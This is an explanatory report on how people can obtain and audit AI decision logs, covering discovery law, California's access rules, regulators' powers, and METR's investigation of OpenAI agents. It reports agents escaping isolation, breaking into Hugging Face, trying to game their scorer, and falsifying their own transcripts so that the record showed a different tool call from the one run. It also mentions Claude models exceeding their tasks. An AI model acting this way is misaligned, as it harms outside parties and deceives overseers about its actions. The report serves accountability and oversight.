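An American claimant would get less before a lawsuit and possibly much more during one. During discovery, each side has to hand over evidence the other requests. In the federal courts, a party can request any material, including logs, that is relevant to a claim or defence, not legally privileged, and proportionate to the case. The other side normally has 30 days to respond. The claimant can also subpoena records from a company she is not suing, such as the developer.

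Trade secrets rarely block discovery completely. A judge can instead issue a protective order that lets only lawyers and experts read the material. In the New York Times case against OpenAI, the publishers obtained an order for 20 million chatbot conversations, far more than anyone could demand under the GDPR's right of access.

Reaching discovery is difficult because a claimant normally has to state enough facts to make her case plausible first, and many of those facts may be in the log. A case against the insurer UnitedHealth shows one way to overcome this. Patients and their families allege that the company used an algorithm instead of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let the breach of contract claim continue, because the company's own policy documents said that clinical staff would make such decisions.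 The travel claimant could make a similar argument if her policy promised that a person would review medical refusals.

Cost is another obstacle. It isn't worth spending tens of thousands of dollars on lawyers to recover the price of a holiday, and small-claims courts generally allow little or no discovery. A group of customers can share the cost, as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs hope to do.

American courts are also more forgiving about lost logs. A company has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it then carelessly loses electronic records that nobody can replace, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the lost records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The EU's presumption of a defect requires no such finding. A developer that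 deleted a reasoning trace after its usual 30 days, before anyone had complained, would probably face no penalty in an American court.

### California's access right

California's privacy regulations give consumers a right to information about significant automated decisions without a lawsuit. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on them. Consumers will then be able to ask why the business used the technology, how the technology processed their personal information to produce its output, and how the business used that output in the decision. The business normally has 45 days to answer in plain language.

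Like the GDPR, California gives people a right to an explanation, which a business can meet without providing the log. The rules let the business leave trade secrets out of the explanation without first showing them to a regulator or a court, so the business makes the initial judgement about what is secret. California residents have a separate right to obtain the personal information that a business has collected about them.

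The right applies only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid it by involving a person who understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A handler who approves every refusal in two seconds would not meet that test, but a consumer would find it hard to prove that this happened without the approval records.

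The rules cover decisions about credit and similar financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Earlier drafts also covered insurance, but the final version does not. A rejected job applicant in California will be able to ask how an AI system assessed her, but the rules will not give that right to a traveller whose insurance claim was refused by an AI agent.

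## Investigation by people outside the company

An affected person who cannot get the log may need somebody else to read it for her. In the travel claim, the insurer's own audit could be enough if the insurer found the outdated medical record, admitted the mistake and paid. The audit is worth much less if it clears the insurer and nobody else can check it. For example, the insurer might describe the model call missing from its log as a harmless retry, and it would have a strong motive to say so even if the model had first proposed paying the claim.

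An honest audit can also be wrong. Anthropic's first explanation of its models' 2026 intrusions was wrong, and its own staff corrected it, but preparing transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, had already exposed a gap in the staff's search.

An outside investigator needs the complete transcripts, because a company that picks the sample can influence the result without altering any entry. She also needs the model version that made the decisions, so that she can rerun one with a single detail changed. Staff must be free to talk to her, because they know how the data was compiled and which decisions nobody wrote down. If she needs the company's permission to publish, the company can suppress any finding it dislikes.

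### Six days at OpenAI

METR got some but not all of these things when it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three visits to OpenAI's offices, totalling six days, by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, a copy of a message board the agents had used, and free use of a model for analysis. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

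The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden text. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages in the store from which they all downloaded software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

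Some agents had also falsified their own transcripts. They assumed the scorer would read the transcript to check how they had obtained the hidden text, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. So they worked out how to make the transcript show one tool call while the computer ran another. In one trial, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7%. All were obvious, small-scale tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. Hashing cannot expose false entries like these, so an auditor would need a separate record from a machine the agent could not reach.

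METR also had to check whether it had the right transcripts. OpenAI assembled the first set, about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI applied a simpler rule, selecting every ExploitGym run from the right dates that mentioned the message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. METR then picked 100 of the board's messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, though most transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent had done. A regulator could run the same test at the insurer by taking 100 refusal emails from the email server and looking for each in the decision log. If she found all 100, the rule of three would put the share of refusals missing from the log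 below about 3%.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. The model made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Its summaries also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent they described. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

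GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice to analyze the reasoning traces, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR saw no specific sign that its analysis was deceptive but could not rule this out. A second analysis by another company's model would have been useful, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its reasoning traces. METR says that people could not have reviewed this much material in the time available.

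The other 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that METR could not use at all. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access either. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented METR from running resampling experiments like Anthropic's. METR's account of why the agents joined the attack therefore relies heavily on the agents' own traces and messages.

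The agreement limited METR to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

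### What redaction does to readers

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR states that, beyond the redactions described in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

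METR knew that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who depends on invitations will face the same pressure.

METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the four intrusions by Claude models and is broader in some respects. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with METR. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. METR had apparently not published its findings by 5 December, when its home page featured the OpenAI investigation but no report on the Claude incidents.

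In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. For METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact any of it.

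When outside investigators get closer access, the company may redact more of their report, because they see more that it wants to protect. In the autumn METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to internal data and staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

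METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than redacting silently, because readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might interpret it differently but cannot examine it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less reason to favour the company.

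Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a particular problem while the science is young. Cotra was one of the METR researchers at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. The travel claim is easier to check because the insurer has a written approval rule. A regulator could publish the finding that nobody approved the refusal, and doing so would reveal nothing about the model.

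### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

Outsiders can sometimes investigate without the company's invitation if a copy of the evidence exists outside its control. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, beside their parked truck in Key Largo, Florida, killing her and severely injuring him. The driver had looked away to retrieve his phone.

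Within moments of the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the central copy too. Bolado (2025) reports in *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* that a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data had disappeared.

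About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the lawyers got the computers back from the police and brought in a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from Tesla computers. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. Greentheonly objected strongly, because starting it could trigger an update and destroy the evidence. He worked from an exact copy, and within minutes he found key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot just after the crash. Tesla later said in court that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

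The recovered data showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should therefore have warned the driver, while Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, in a verdict worth $243 million. Tesla asked the judge to throw the verdict out. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". The judge did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered it to pay what the victims' side had spent on retrieving it.

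Few people in dispute with an AI company will be this lucky. The police had kept the car's computers for five years, but a hosted language model runs entirely on machines that belong to the developer or its cloud supplier. The method may no longer work even for cars, since greentheonly says Tesla has tightened its controls and he could not extract the data after a similar crash today. The travel claimant's expert would have to rely on records that other companies hold, such as the database company's query log.

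### What regulators can demand

Regulators can also investigate without the company's invitation. Under Article 21 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give a national authority access to the system's logs on a reasoned request, as far as the provider controls them. The Digital Omnibus postponed both this duty and the logging duties until December 2027 at the earliest. For general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer that refuses access.

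The travel claims agent is probably not a high-risk system, so an insurance regulator would rely on financial law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires an insurer's contract with an outside IT supplier to let the regulator inspect the supplier if the service supports a critical or important function. Claims handling seems likely to count as such a function, which would give the regulator a good basis for demanding the reasoning trace from the developer. If the developer deletes traces on the usual schedule, the regulator would have to act within 30 days.

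A regulator also has to know that something has gone wrong. Several rules require companies to report incidents:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days for a serious incident, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, otherwise 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
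| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days for a critical safety incident, 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Article 73 also protects evidence by prohibiting the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities. Otherwise, an insurer or developer that quickly fixed a faulty system could make a replay impossible. Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

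SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a short description of the incident but gives the state office that receives it no power to demand the logs. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to elicit this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI might qualify, but the Claude intrusions probably would not, because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence.

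All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or, in some cases, of the system's part in it. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 intrusion until August. A company that rarely examines its logs could therefore report an incident seven months after it happened and still meet every deadline.

### Who could do this work

METR is about as independent as an invited investigator can be. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. It does accept free use of their models. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR does not fully meet that standard, because it needed $400,000 of OpenAI's credits to finish its work.

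A government body can avoid some of this dependence by running the tests itself, because it then holds the transcripts. On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task in nine of 43 test runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and a separate report by the institute followed in October, so readers could compare two accounts of the incident. However, the institute had its own stake in the matter, because it had deliberately given the model internet access. This was its standard practice at the time, and it has since stopped doing so.

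Companies have reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator that works for several rivals holds secrets from all of them and is an attractive target. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it regards both incidents as near misses and has since spent more on security. Companies can reduce the risk by having investigators work on their premises, as OpenAI did, but the investigators then depend on the company for every extra file.

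Cost is less of an obstacle than it appears from the OpenAI figures. METR's $400,000 comes to about $300 for each of 1,300 very long transcripts. The travel claim's transcript is perhaps 50,000 tokens long, at least 20 times shorter than one of a million tokens, so an AI could read it for a few dollars. The expensive part is hiring a person who can tell when the AI is wrong, and such people are scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, announced or began investigations with the same nonprofit within six weeks of each other.

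Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a more permanent arrangement proposed by Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability. The United States would have a national incident-reporting system to help decide what to audit first. An independent board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee their work. Certified auditors would get data through a regulator, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, instead of asking the company. They would also have legal protection, because some companies had used anti-hacking laws and lawsuits against outsiders who examined their systems.

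This would remove the need for invitations, which is the main weakness of METR's position. But a board has to know what competent work looks like before it can certify anyone. Raji conceded in 2021 that the field had no professional code or agreed standard for a thorough audit, and Cotra's complaint five years later shows that there is still no such standard for the hardest questions. Certification could start with disputes like the travel claim, because a board could already write a test for the skills they require. In these disputes, an auditor mostly compares log entries with written rules, checks that no entries are missing and confirms which versions were in use.
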